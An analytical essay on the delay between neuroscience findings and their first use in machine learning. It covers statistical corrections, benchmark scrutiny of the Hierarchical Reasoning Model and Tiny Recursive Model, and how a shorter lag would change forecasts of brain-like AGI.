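The first two rows leave out the dendrite finding because it is only six years old. After the first, each figure in the last column is the previous row's figure multiplied by the share of that row's findings that had a shorter lag. For example, two thirds of the findings counted at 13 years had shorter lags, so the estimate for 7 years or less is 1 × 2/3. The correction raises the average lag from 6 years to 7.3.

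This average applies only to lags of up to 21 years, the age of the oldest of the four findings. The data don't show how many lags are longer, and the exponential model can estimate this only by extending a curve beyond the observations. Seaman and colleagues warn that a curve can fit the observed delays perfectly and still be badly wrong about the unobserved ones, for instance if a separate group has much longer delays. That is quite possible here, since findings that are ahead of their time or published in obscure journals might wait far longer than others.

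Researchers have been slow to adopt these corrections outside the study of epidemics. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, noted that nobody had yet used them to study how soon drugs cause side effects. No published study seems to have applied them to how long neuroscience findings take to reach machine learning.

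### What a fair test would look like

It is better to choose the findings first and then track what happened to them. Those still unused are then right-censored rather than truncated, which means researchers know that they exist and that their lag is longer than their current age. Charniga and colleagues recommend following delays forward from the first event in this way, and point out that discarding the censored cases would bring back the truncation.

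A test could work as follows:

1. For each year since 1950, list the 20 neuroscience findings that other neuroscientists cited most in the first five years after publication.
2. Have two people independently read the machine-learning papers that cite each finding, and date the first one whose design it shaped.
3. Record every unused finding as censored at its present age.
4. Compare the share of findings used by the same age, such as ten years, in different periods.

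If only neuroscientists' citations count, a finding can't get onto the list just because engineers used it. A list of prize-winning discoveries would be easier to compile, but prize committees often wait decades, and a discovery's later success in AI might influence their choice. It would also help to publish the rules before looking at the outcomes, as Senge did for part of his test of the fly hash.

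In the model with a mean lag of 25 years, 33% of findings are first used within ten years, whether they date from 1960, 2000 or 2015. Comparing findings at the same age therefore correctly shows no change in the lag. For findings less than ten years old, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each finding for as long as it has been observed.

Some problems would remain. As neuroscience grows, the top 20 findings of each year become a more select group, while a fixed percentage would include more minor findings, so it makes sense to try both. A higher share in use after ten years could also mean that engineers eventually use more of the findings, rather than that they use them sooner. To tell which, we would need to follow each group until new uses become rare.

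The sample would also have to be much larger than the present list. If the true share of findings used within ten years rose from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 findings from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Sampling 20 findings a year would provide that many in a decade.

The closest precedent is a study from medicine, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, which selected 101 articles for their promise, regardless of what became of them. All the articles came from one five-year period, so the study couldn't show whether the lag was changing. But it found that technologies reached human trials about eight times as fast when an author of the original article worked in industry (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Several of the recent transfers to machine learning also involved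 people who knew both fields. A fair test should therefore record who made each transfer, to separate a general change in the lag from the work of a few unusually well-placed teams.

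## Whether the conditions for transfer have improved

The dated cases are too few to show whether the lag has fallen, but some proposed causes of a decline are easier to measure. For a finding to reach machine learning, somebody has to notice it, turn it into an algorithm and test the result. A larger field and faster publishing should help with noticing, and shared benchmarks should help with testing. Testing has clearly become quicker. There is much less evidence that engineers now notice findings about the brain sooner, and some evidence that a smaller share of engineers look for them.

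### Growth of the field

The lag ends when any one group uses a finding, so adding researchers can shorten it even if none of them works faster. Suppose ten research groups each have the same small chance of using a finding in any year, and the average wait for the first use is 14 years. With 125 such groups, the average wait would fall to 14 × 10/125, or about 1.1 years.

AI research has grown by about that factor. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) counted the papers in four AI categories of arXiv, a preprint server, and found about 3,000 from 2013 and 37,626 from 2022. Some of the increase probably came from people who used to publish without posting preprints, but that can hardly account for a twelvefold rise.

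Even the more cautious correction for missing long lags puts the average recent lag at about seven years, far above one year, so the simple model must leave something out. It may omit changes in the share of AI researchers who follow neuroscience. If 5% of the 2013 AI papers drew on neuroscience and only 0.4% of the 2022 papers did, that would be about 150 papers in each year, and growth in the total number of AI papers would have made no difference. The number of neuroscience findings also matters, because researchers can read only so many. In 2020, Chance and colleagues thought that attempts to build neuroscience into AI were growing more slowly than the supply of data about the brain.

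The available citation counts mostly cover fields neighbouring neuroscience. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a large database of papers to trace what AI researchers have cited since 1950. Early AI papers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. A summary on one researcher's website, *evolution of AI*, also mentions AI's declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science. According to a blog post about the study, *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024), one of the study's charts shows that AI's citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell steadily until 1990.

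Psychology is an imperfect stand-in for neuroscience, and the timing of two transfers suggests that citations don't predict them well. Fukushima published the neocognitron in the middle of that decline in citations, and LeCun's group trained its zip-code network near the end of it. Evidently a few interested engineers can transfer an idea even when most of the field is paying attention to other things.

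A newer count, *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,006 papers on language models from leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025, along with the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. So AI researchers do still cite psychology, contrary to the blog post's title. But 1,006 papers are a small part of what those venues published, and the count doesn't show what share of all AI research draws on psychology, let alone neuroscience.

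### Preprints and younger references

A preprint lets people read a result months before a journal publishes it. The preprint on elastic weight consolidation came out three months before the journal version, and the fly hashing paper appeared nine months after submission. Such delays matter for a case like ADA, the activation function that followed the human dendrite recordings within three months. But they explain very little of the gap between the neocognitron's lag of 18 years and the fly hash's lag of 4, since nine months is about 5% of that 14-year gap.

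Preprints also came late to biology. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biologists, opened in November 2013. By then, journals had published three of the four recent experimental findings: grid cells, stable dendritic spines and the wiring of the fly's olfactory system.

Preprints could have a larger indirect effect if they have changed what researchers read. AI researchers certainly cite newer work than they used to. Nguyen and Eger measured the average age of the references in arXiv papers, in years:

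| arXiv category | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Populations and evolution (biology) | 14.0 | 14.6 |

The 2013 figure for artificial intelligence looks like an outlier, since it fell to 12.2 years a year later. But the average for the other three AI categories still falls from 10.5 years to 6.6. Preprints alone can't explain this drop, because the researchers covered by the last two rows post on the same server and still cite work as old as they did before.

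Nguyen and Eger think the cause is how fast the AI field produces new papers. A simple calculation supports this. If a field's yearly output has long grown at a continuous rate g, its average paper is 1/g years old. The average age is 20 years at 5% growth and 3.6 years at 28%, the growth rate of AI papers in their data. So researchers who picked references at random from their own field would cite newer work as growth sped up, even if their habits stayed the same.

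Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, doubt that growth is the whole explanation. In their much larger database, the age of references in language technology research had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, and by 10.4% after they adjusted for the number of papers. They suggest that preprint servers probably contributed, along with reviewers and institutions that favour recent references. But their adjustment is too crude to really test Nguyen and Eger's explanation, because it divides the age of the references by the logarithm of the number of papers and ignores how old the available papers are.

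*Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of language technology research, gives a rough idea of how much the type of publication matters. It found that the average reference was 7.2 years old in journal articles and 5.9 years old in conference papers, which usually come out faster. Even if publishing speed caused the whole difference, its effect would be only 1.3 years.

*Citation Amnesia* finds that the computer science cited by language researchers is mostly 4 to 10 years old, while the work they cite from other fields is more often 10 to 20 years old, with a noticeable share up to 40. The average age is about 13 years for mathematics and linguistics, but 4.1 for engineering. The paper doesn't give a figure for neuroscience. These ages are not transfer lags, since researchers can cite an old textbook without being the first to use its ideas. Still, they suggest that researchers who keep up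 with last year's papers in their own field read much older work from most others.

Younger references could even make the lag look shorter while ideas are being lost. In the earlier model, lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 14 years. If engineers stopped reading anything more than ten years old, they would use only 51% of the findings they would otherwise have used, with an average lag of 14 − 10/(e^(10/14) − 1), or about 4.4 years. Transfer would seem about three times as fast, although no finding had reached machine learning any sooner.

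### Benchmarks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It is the best recent example of how benchmarks affect a brain-inspired idea. Their paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), presents it as a brain-inspired design that processes information in a hierarchy and on several timescales. They complain that such ideas have mostly stayed in the academic literature while AI developers keep building models without a hierarchy.

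HRM solves puzzles on grids, such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. HRM has two modules, a fast one that works on details and a slow one that plans. It goes through these steps:

1. The fast module updates its internal state several times, using the puzzle and the current state of the slow module.
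2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the result.
3. After a few such cycles, the model produces an answer and a score that determines whether to stop.
4. If it continues, it starts again from where it left off and refines the answer. This is the outer loop.

HRM has 27 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and trained on about 1,000 examples. It reportedly solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The release drew more than 4 million views on social media.

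ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then checked the result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress. The ARC-AGI-1 run took just over nine hours and cost $148.50.

ARC Prize also changed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. The differences below are in percentage points on the public tasks.

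| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with many passes, but allow only one when solving | More than 15 points higher than training with one |
| Leave out all training tasks except those in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
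| Train on 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The hierarchy, HRM's main biological idea, made little difference. HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may even overstate the hierarchy's benefit, because HRM used more computation and ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. Most of the performance came from the outer loop and from training on the example grids of the test tasks. HRM was not trained on the answers to those tasks, but it could only attempt puzzles whose examples it had trained on, so its score is weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

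Engineers had a refinement loop before HRM. The Universal Transformer, an older design, already combined one with a way of deciding when to stop. Supporters of HRM could reply that the loop is brain-like too, since brains are full of feedback connections and the HRM paper describes its loop as recurrent connectivity. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) confirms that repetition helps. HRM and other models that repeat their computation, including the Universal Transformer, steadily corrected their errors over 16 steps, while models without repetition stayed at more than 30 wrong cells.

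### The smaller model without the brain

Four months after HRM came out, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She kept the two internal states but used a single network with only two layers to update both, and presented the design as a simplification of HRM rather than a better copy of the brain. In the notation of *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the updates are

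z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x), repeated several times, then z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

where x is the puzzle, z_L is the fast state, z_H is the slow state, and f is the network. HRM has a separate network for each line.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 2 | 1 |
| Weights | 27 million | 5–7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | about 40% | about 45% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |

The Sudoku figures come from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which also describes a change in how the model learns. To save memory, HRM computes its weight updates from only the last steps of a cycle, on the assumption that its internal states have settled by then. TRM traces the error back through a whole cycle. The paper lists several other studies that cast doubt on the hierarchy, including one in which the fast module alone did about as well as the full HRM.

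TRM's score also warrants some caution. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) attribute a substantial part of it to having the model solve many altered copies of each puzzle and take a majority vote. ARC Prize still gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards.

HRM might still count as a documented transfer, because ideas about the brain did shape its design. But it would be a mistake to credit those ideas with its benchmark success, and the lag has no obvious starting date because a hierarchy of timescales is such a general property. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* may also bring the idea back in another form. It uses a single state, but adds running averages over short and long periods and reads the answer from the long-period ones. This is a kind of separation between timescales, but the formula makes no reference to planning and working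 regions in the brain.

### Quick tests and slow ideas

Researchers took only a few months to confirm a surprising claim about HRM, find out which parts mattered and build a smaller model that did better. After the neocognitron appeared in 1980, nine years passed before Le Cun and colleagues tested a similar network on real mail. This faster testing is the clearest improvement in any of the conditions for transfer. Benchmarks can shorten the time from an idea's first use to benchmark success or a justified rejection, but they don't help researchers find ideas in neuroscience journals.

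Benchmarks also favour methods that perform well immediately. A new method has to compete with established ones whose settings many people have spent years adjusting. ADA, for example, was run with settings chosen for ReLU. As late as 2010, convolutional networks only roughly matched hand-designed features on photographs of objects, so a researcher who judged by that benchmark alone would have had little reason to continue working on them. Wahle and colleagues mention the LSTM, a network with a form of memory, as another idea that became practical only once there was enough computing power.

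Nobody can count the good ideas that researchers gave up after a disappointing first score, so the size of the loss is unknown. It may be smaller now than in 1980, because code and data stay online and anyone can repeat the test later on faster machines. That only helps if somebody remembers the idea, and the work that AI papers cite is getting more recent.

### How the fields drifted apart

While testing became easier, many engineers lost interest in the brain. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues, who wanted more exchange between the two fields, remarked that it had become less common. An essay in Asterisk suggests that DeepMind's 2013 Atari agent was perhaps the high point of optimism about brain-inspired AI. By around 2020, according to the same essay, many researchers had accepted the "bitter lesson" that Sutton described in 2019. Sutton, who had developed temporal-difference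 learning, argued that simple, general methods with a great deal of data and computing power beat methods with hand-crafted details. If he is right, an engineer who spends a year adapting a finding about the brain may get worse results than one who spends the year training a larger network.

The transformer seemed to prove the point. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recalls that around ten years ago, recurrent networks, which the brain had inspired, looked like the way to handle speech and language. The transformer replaced them after 2017, and the essay lists several ways in which it is unlike a brain:

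- It has no recurrent connections and no activity of its own between steps. It keeps track of what it has written by reading a longer and longer input.
- It has no sense of time. Each word carries a label for its position, and a chatbot cannot wait ten seconds before it answers unless it uses another program.
- Its attention mechanism calculates how strongly each word relates to every other. This involves multiplying the activities of units by each other, which would be awkward for neurons to do.

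Zador and colleagues credit neuroscience with more influence. They describe attention-based networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain, and cite work from 1998, 2010 and 2015. Both accounts may be right. Some early attention networks chose which part of an image to look at next, roughly as eyes do, whereas a transformer compares every part of its input with every other part. Whatever engineers took from neuroscience had changed a great deal by 2017, and neither account includes a finding about the brain that shaped the transformer itself.

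Drift of this kind isn't new. According to The Transmitter's essay, John von Neumann's 1945 design for the modern computer cited only one work, the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. This doesn't belong among the dated cases because it concerns computer design rather than machine learning, but the lag was two years, at a time before preprints, benchmarks or dedicated funding. Computer science and neuroscience then quickly drifted apart. Fast transfer is evidently possible without these modern advantages, and one fast transfer doesn't mean that more will follow.

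Neuroscience has changed too, in ways that may make its findings harder to use. Chance and colleagues argue that Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex may have influenced engineers partly because nobody had checked it against the anatomy, which left it simple enough to copy. Computational neuroscientists now more often build detailed models constrained by huge datasets, but the added detail won't necessarily help engineers. The Transmitter's essay notes that every connection in ChatGPT is known, yet knowing them hasn't produced a deep understanding of how it works, and a complete wiring map of a brain might likewise disappoint engineers.

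Some evidence suggests that neuroscience and AI are getting closer. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* concludes that they continue to grow together, especially in research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* finds that AI-related papers made up 3% of the neuroscience papers it studied from 1970 to 2019, but around 10% at the end of that period. ETO, which tracks research on emerging technologies, reports that the number of articles combining AI and neuroscience grew by 57% in the United States, 144% in China and 254% in India between 2019 and 2024.

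These studies mostly count neuroscientists who use AI as a tool, for example to analyse brain scans, so they don't measure transfers from neuroscience to machine learning. Such people could still help if they later carry ideas back to machine learning, since most of the recent transfers involved someone who knew both fields. But *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* also finds that researchers who use AI have become more isolated from other neuroscientists since 1970, and that much of their work comes from people who trained in mathematics, engineering or similar subjects before moving into neuroscience.

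Drift between neuroscience and machine learning could shorten the recorded lags if the only remaining transfers come from teams that include a neuroscientist. Such teams hear about findings early. A useful finding that none of them follows may go unused indefinitely, so its lag would not be recorded.

The bitter lesson counts against copying details of the brain's wiring, but less clearly against learning from how the brain sets its goals. The Asterisk essay argues that engineers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored the signals that training should aim at. The brain may use many such signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine cells, each reaching its own part of the mushroom body, whereas most of the algorithms described so far learn from a single reward or error. This is still a proposal for research, and the essay concedes that the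 theory behind it needs much more work and testing.

### Research by AI agents

AI systems that do research could change all of this, because they could read far more neuroscience than any engineer has time for. None of the transfers dated so far began with an AI agent finding an idea in the neuroscience literature, so the possible effects can only be inferred from the older cases.

Agents would probably help most with findings as easy to try out as the human dendrite spikes, because an agent could try thousands of them. They would help less with ideas like the convolutional network, whose longest delay came from a lack of data and computing power.

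Testing on that scale also produces false successes. If agents tried 1,000 useless ideas and kept each one that beat the standard method at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would pass by luck. Agents that chose ideas by their first benchmark score would also drop anything that didn't win immediately, as human researchers tend to, but faster. The tests on HRM suggest that agents would be more useful for testing which parts of a brain-inspired system matter, which is tedious, well-defined work that few researchers do as thoroughly as ARC Prize did.

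If agents start to find useful ideas in old neuroscience, the average lag will at first go up. A finding from 1975 that an agent first used in 2027 would have a lag of 52 years, longer than any lag to first use recorded so far. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that transfer had slowed, even though machine learning was making better use of neuroscience than before. The share of findings in use ten years after publication would be a better measure, because late uses of old findings would not affect it.

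## What a shorter lag would mean for forecasts of brain-like AGI

Suppose brain-like AGI depends on one finding about the brain that machine learning has not used yet. Its arrival date is then the sum of three terms:

arrival = year of publication + transfer lag + years of engineering and training

The lag here ends with the first machine-learning paper based on the finding, so the third term covers everything from that paper to a trained, working system.

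A lag 20 years shorter would usually bring the expected arrival of brain-like AGI less than 20 years closer. This is because if engineers pick up findings quickly and nobody has picked up the one that brain-like AGI needs, that finding probably hasn't been published yet.

### Byrnes's estimates

In January 2026, Steven Byrnes revised *Two subsystems*, the third post in his introductory series, and repeated his overall guess of 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2031 to 2051. He expects the third term, which includes debugging, scaling up and training, to add only a couple of years. This leaves about 3 to 23 years for publication and transfer together, which he doesn't divide further.

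He gives his reasons in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability). He expects a different kind of algorithm, not large language models, to become AGI. To people who think five years is too soon, he points out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. In that time developers also had to build huge data centres and train a workforce, and he thinks the next kind of AI won't require either. To people who think 25 years is too long, he replies that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Researchers were confused about causal inference for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework for it.

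His estimate for engineering used to be longer. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a 2021 post that reasons from assumptions he only partly held, he noted that deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion weights. He expected much of the hardware and expertise to carry over to a new algorithm, so he guessed 3 to 6 years. He put the chance that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of understanding the algorithm at more than about one in four.

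The convolutional network took 32 years to go from first use to the start of standard use, so even the longer of these estimates may be too short. Byrnes doesn't expect a similar wait for computing power, because he guesses that one consumer graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. That guess rests on his views about which computations the brain performs, and nobody has tested it. If it is badly wrong, engineering could be the longest of the three terms.

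### Neuroscience is old

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Without the success of language models, the commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within 5 or 10 years. Byrnes concedes most of the premise. He writes that nobody knows how the cortex works, that there are dozens of conflicting theories, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not settled the question.

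Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much weight to give the long search. After n years of failure, it puts the chance of success in the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). Counting from Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, n is 64, which gives 13% for the next ten years and 28% for the next 25. So the field's age is a good reason not to be confident of an early discovery, but it doesn't justify ruling one out.

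Another commenter objects that the rule treats 1965 and 2026 as equally good years to search, even though computing has become much cheaper. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. The commenter estimates that this much computing costs about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030, so researchers will be able to run many experiments on that scale. Even so, the commenter gives AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if progress with language models stalls. The first commenter was not persuaded and asked why a single lifetime is the right measure when evolution drew on far more data.

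Cheap computing mainly shortens the third term. It shortens the first only if experiments on computers can reveal how the brain works or make that knowledge unnecessary.

People may also be unable to work out the algorithm for general intelligence. Azerbayev (2022) uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the assumption that the algorithm in the human genome is "legible enough for a human to deduce and reverse-engineer". If this is false, the first term is infinite and the lag makes no difference. Byrnes replies that the genome is small, so the algorithm must be fairly simple. But a third commenter points out that a short program can still be very hard to read.

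His better argument is that engineers need to understand much less about the brain than neuroscientists want to. In *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, he compares the knowledge needed to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train a convolutional network. Fukushima's experience supports this argument, since he built the neocognitron on an account of the visual cortex that he knew was out of date.

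### Learning algorithms or reward signals

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts life producing random output and learns everything useful from experience. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and sends the rewards and other signals that determine what the first part learns.

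He thinks researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning part within a decade or two, though it might take longer. The innate part may be much easier to replace. He suggests that a drive for curiosity, a drive to pay attention to human language and activity, and perhaps a few other signals might be enough for a system that is capable but not necessarily safe. A competent researcher might get these signals right after a couple of tries, or it might turn out to be very hard.

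Adam Marblestone argues in his Asterisk essay that the gap between AI and the brain lies in reward signals rather than learning algorithms. One piece of evidence is a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Much of the brain's evolved detail seems to be in those regions.

Byrnes has a theory of how these innate signals connect to learned concepts such as friendship. Marblestone thinks that refining and testing it would take brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and that results would probably take more than a few years even then. He is writing about a theory that might help make AI safe, and doesn't offer a timetable for AGI. But if AGI does need these signals, publication could easily be the slowest of the three terms. MICrONS took six years to go from a call for proposals to public data on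 one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

A map may not be enough either. Another of Byrnes's posts, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, quotes a discussion of a circuit of a few dozen neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Decades of mapping its wiring, recording its activity and modeling it on computers have not fully explained how it produces its limited functions.

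The forecast therefore depends on which signals AGI needs. Byrnes believes it doesn't need social instincts such as sympathy and guilt, since some highly capable people lack the usual ones. He expects developers to leave them out at first. If he is right, the findings that would help make a capable system safe could easily be published later than those needed to build it.

### Is the needed finding already in print?

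A simple example shows how the lag affects the first term. Suppose there are even odds that neuroscientists published the needed finding in 2010. Otherwise, they have yet to publish it. As before, lags follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. By 2026, a finding from 2010 would have gone unused for 16 years, which has probability e^(−16/μ). Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the finding is already in print:

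P = e^(−16/μ) / (1 + e^(−16/μ))

Let μ be the mean lag between a discovery's publication and its first use in machine learning, and let P be the probability that the discovery brain-like AGI needs is already in print. If it is in print but unused, the expected wait for its first use is still μ, because the expected remaining time in an exponential lag doesn't depend on how many years have passed. If it isn't in print, suppose that publication is 20 years away on average. Averaged over both cases, the expected wait before engineering starts is μ + 20(1 − P).

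| | Mean lag 25 years | Mean lag 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a 2010 finding would still be unused | 53% | 4% |
| Chance that the finding is already in print | 35% | 4% |
| Expected years until publication | 13 | 19 |
| Expected years from then to first use | 25 | 5 |
| Expected wait before engineering | 38 | 24 |

In the last column, the lag is 20 years shorter, but the wait is only 14 years shorter. The wait falls by 6 years less than the lag because a finding that engineers would have used quickly has probably not been made yet.

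Adding two years for engineering gives expected arrival dates of about 2066 and 2052. Both are later than Byrnes's range, but this isn't evidence against his forecast, because the even odds and the 20 years are made up. The example also leaves out reinvention, which he allows for. But a typical lag of 25 years would be hard to reconcile with his forecast unless the finding is already published or is adopted faster than most.

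The 20 years until publication is the easiest assumption to vary:

| Years until an unpublished finding appears | Expected wait, mean lag 25 | Expected wait, mean lag 5 | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 | 38 | 24 | 14 |
| 40 | 51 | 43 | 8 |
| 80 | 77 | 82 | −4 |

Beyond about 65 years, someone who believes lags are short should expect a longer wait for brain-like AGI than someone who believes they are long. Short lags don't cause delay, but they leave little hope that the needed discovery is already in the older neuroscience literature.

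### A lag that has only just fallen

The example compares a lag that has always been 5 years with one that has always been 25. If the lag instead fell from 25 years to 5 in 2026, the previous 16 years of silence would be no more informative than under the long lag, and the chance that the finding is in print would stay at 35%. The expected wait would be 18 years, so the forecast date would be the full 20 years earlier.

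If the lag fell in 2012, at the start of the deep-learning era, engineers would have had 14 years with the shorter lag in which to use the finding. The expected wait is then 24 years, the same as if the lag had always been short. A forecaster therefore needs to know when the lag fell as well as how far, but the dated cases can't establish that it fell at all.

The example also assumes that engineers eventually use every useful finding. Suppose instead that they permanently overlook half of them and use the rest after 5 years on average. The chance that a 2010 finding is still unused rises from 4% to 52%, and the chance that the needed finding is already in print rises to 34%, almost what it was with a mean lag of 25 years. A few quick successes are therefore weak evidence of how many useful findings remain unused in the literature. But a finding that everyone overlooks won't lead to AGI unless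 somebody goes back and looks for it, which AI research agents might do.

### The stock of unused findings

The stock of unused findings is all the published neuroscience that would help machine learning but has not been used there. If neuroscientists publish two useful findings a year and machine learning researchers take 25 years on average to use each one, the stock settles at 2 × 25 = 50 findings. With an average lag of 5 years, it settles at 10.

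When the lag drops from 25 years to 5, engineers at first use 10 findings a year instead of 2. This lasts only until they have used the 40 extra findings that the shorter lag makes available. The rate then returns to 2 a year, which is how fast neuroscientists publish new findings. A shorter lag therefore gives machine learning a one-off boost, and a forecaster who assumed the boost would continue would predict brain-like AGI too early.

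Byrnes thinks that once researchers understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, about 100,000 papers on the details will quickly become useful. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang". On this view, many findings go unused because nobody has the main idea that would make sense of them. Their lags would be long until that idea appeared and then very short.

The dopamine cases offer some support, because the differences between dopamine cells attracted little interest until distributional learning gave them a meaning. But that was a transfer into neuroscience involving one dataset. One commenter doubts that everything would come together so quickly, and expects it to take a while to get from an inefficient first version to one as efficient as the brain. The other transfers better support the commenter's view. Engineers usually took one simple idea from the brain and left out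 the details, so it is unclear how much they would want from the 100,000 papers.

### If AGI needs several findings

The same commenters disagree about how many ideas are missing. One suggests, purely as an illustration, that the brain might rely on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution improves brains in small steps, so each innovation was probably useful on its own.

If AGI needs several findings, it can't be built until the slowest one comes into use. Suppose engineers work on three at once, and the lags are independent and exponentially distributed with mean μ. The last finding then comes into use after μ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) years on average, which is about 46 years for a mean lag of 25 and about 9 years for a mean lag of 5. Shortening the mean lag therefore saves more time when AGI needs several findings than when it needs only one.

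A shorter lag saves more time with three findings than with one. Suppose that each of the three independently has the same chance of being in print as in the first example, and that any unpublished ones appear in exactly 20 years. The expected wait is then about 61 years with the long lag and 29 with the short one, a saving of 32 years, compared with 14 for a single finding. Under either lag, at least one of the three is almost certainly unpublished.

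The waits would be even longer if engineers had to use one finding before they could see why the next was useful. Byrnes's overhang would shorten the waits, because the first finding would make the others easy to use.

### If engineers reinvent the mechanism

Engineers may not need neuroscience to find the mechanism that brain-like AGI still lacks. They developed temporal-difference learning and experience replay without recordings of the corresponding brain activity. If they can invent the missing mechanism the same way, the lag will affect when AGI arrives only if they can get it from neuroscience sooner.

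Suppose that reinvention is equally likely in any year and takes 30 years on average. If there is a single finding and it is published after a fixed 20 years, the expected wait before engineering begins falls to about 19 years with the long lag and 16 with the short one. Cutting the lag by 20 years then shortens the expected wait by less than 3 years, because reinvention has already removed most of the long waits.

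If reinvention takes much longer than 30 years, the result moves back towards the original 14. The deep-learning era makes fast reinvention quite believable, since the transformer did not depend on any particular finding about the brain. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next kind of AI, as programming tools do, but not to invent it by themselves. If he is wrong and they can invent it, reinvention could be faster and the lag would matter even less.

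### How much warning there would be

A shorter lag also shortens the time between the publication of the last finding and a working system. If engineering takes two years, this warning time averages 27 years for a mean lag of 25 years and 7 years for a mean lag of 5. The warning could be much shorter than average, since the chance that engineers use a finding within two years of publication is about 8% with the long lag and 33% with the short one.

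A long lag gives useful warning only if somebody recognises the finding. With the long lag in the first example, there is a 35% chance that the decisive paper came out in 2010 and nobody noticed what it meant. With the short lag, the paper is almost certainly still to come, so watching new neuroscience for it makes more sense. But anyone who could recognise a decisive paper could probably start building on it too.

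Byrnes expects even less warning from the AI systems themselves. He thinks the new approach will go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and possibly in no time at all. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that this transition will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says the scenario *AI-2027* involves millions. The transition is already included in the engineering term, so its length shouldn't be added to his couple of years.

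He has two main reasons. First, language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch. It would therefore have solved most of the hard problems before it did anything that language models couldn't. Second, once it reached human level, its developers could make it larger and faster and run many copies. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which also started from scratch and needed very little extra work to go from skilled to far better than human players.

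In the most detailed reply in the comments, one commenter argues that weaker versions would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models and use them. The basic design of language models is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet getting from it to today's systems took years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. The commenter expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Byrnes answers that his two years start only when the new approach does something impressive that existing methods can't.

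The quick scrutiny of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model suggests that people would soon notice a promising brain-inspired system once it did well on a benchmark, but a few months is still not much warning.

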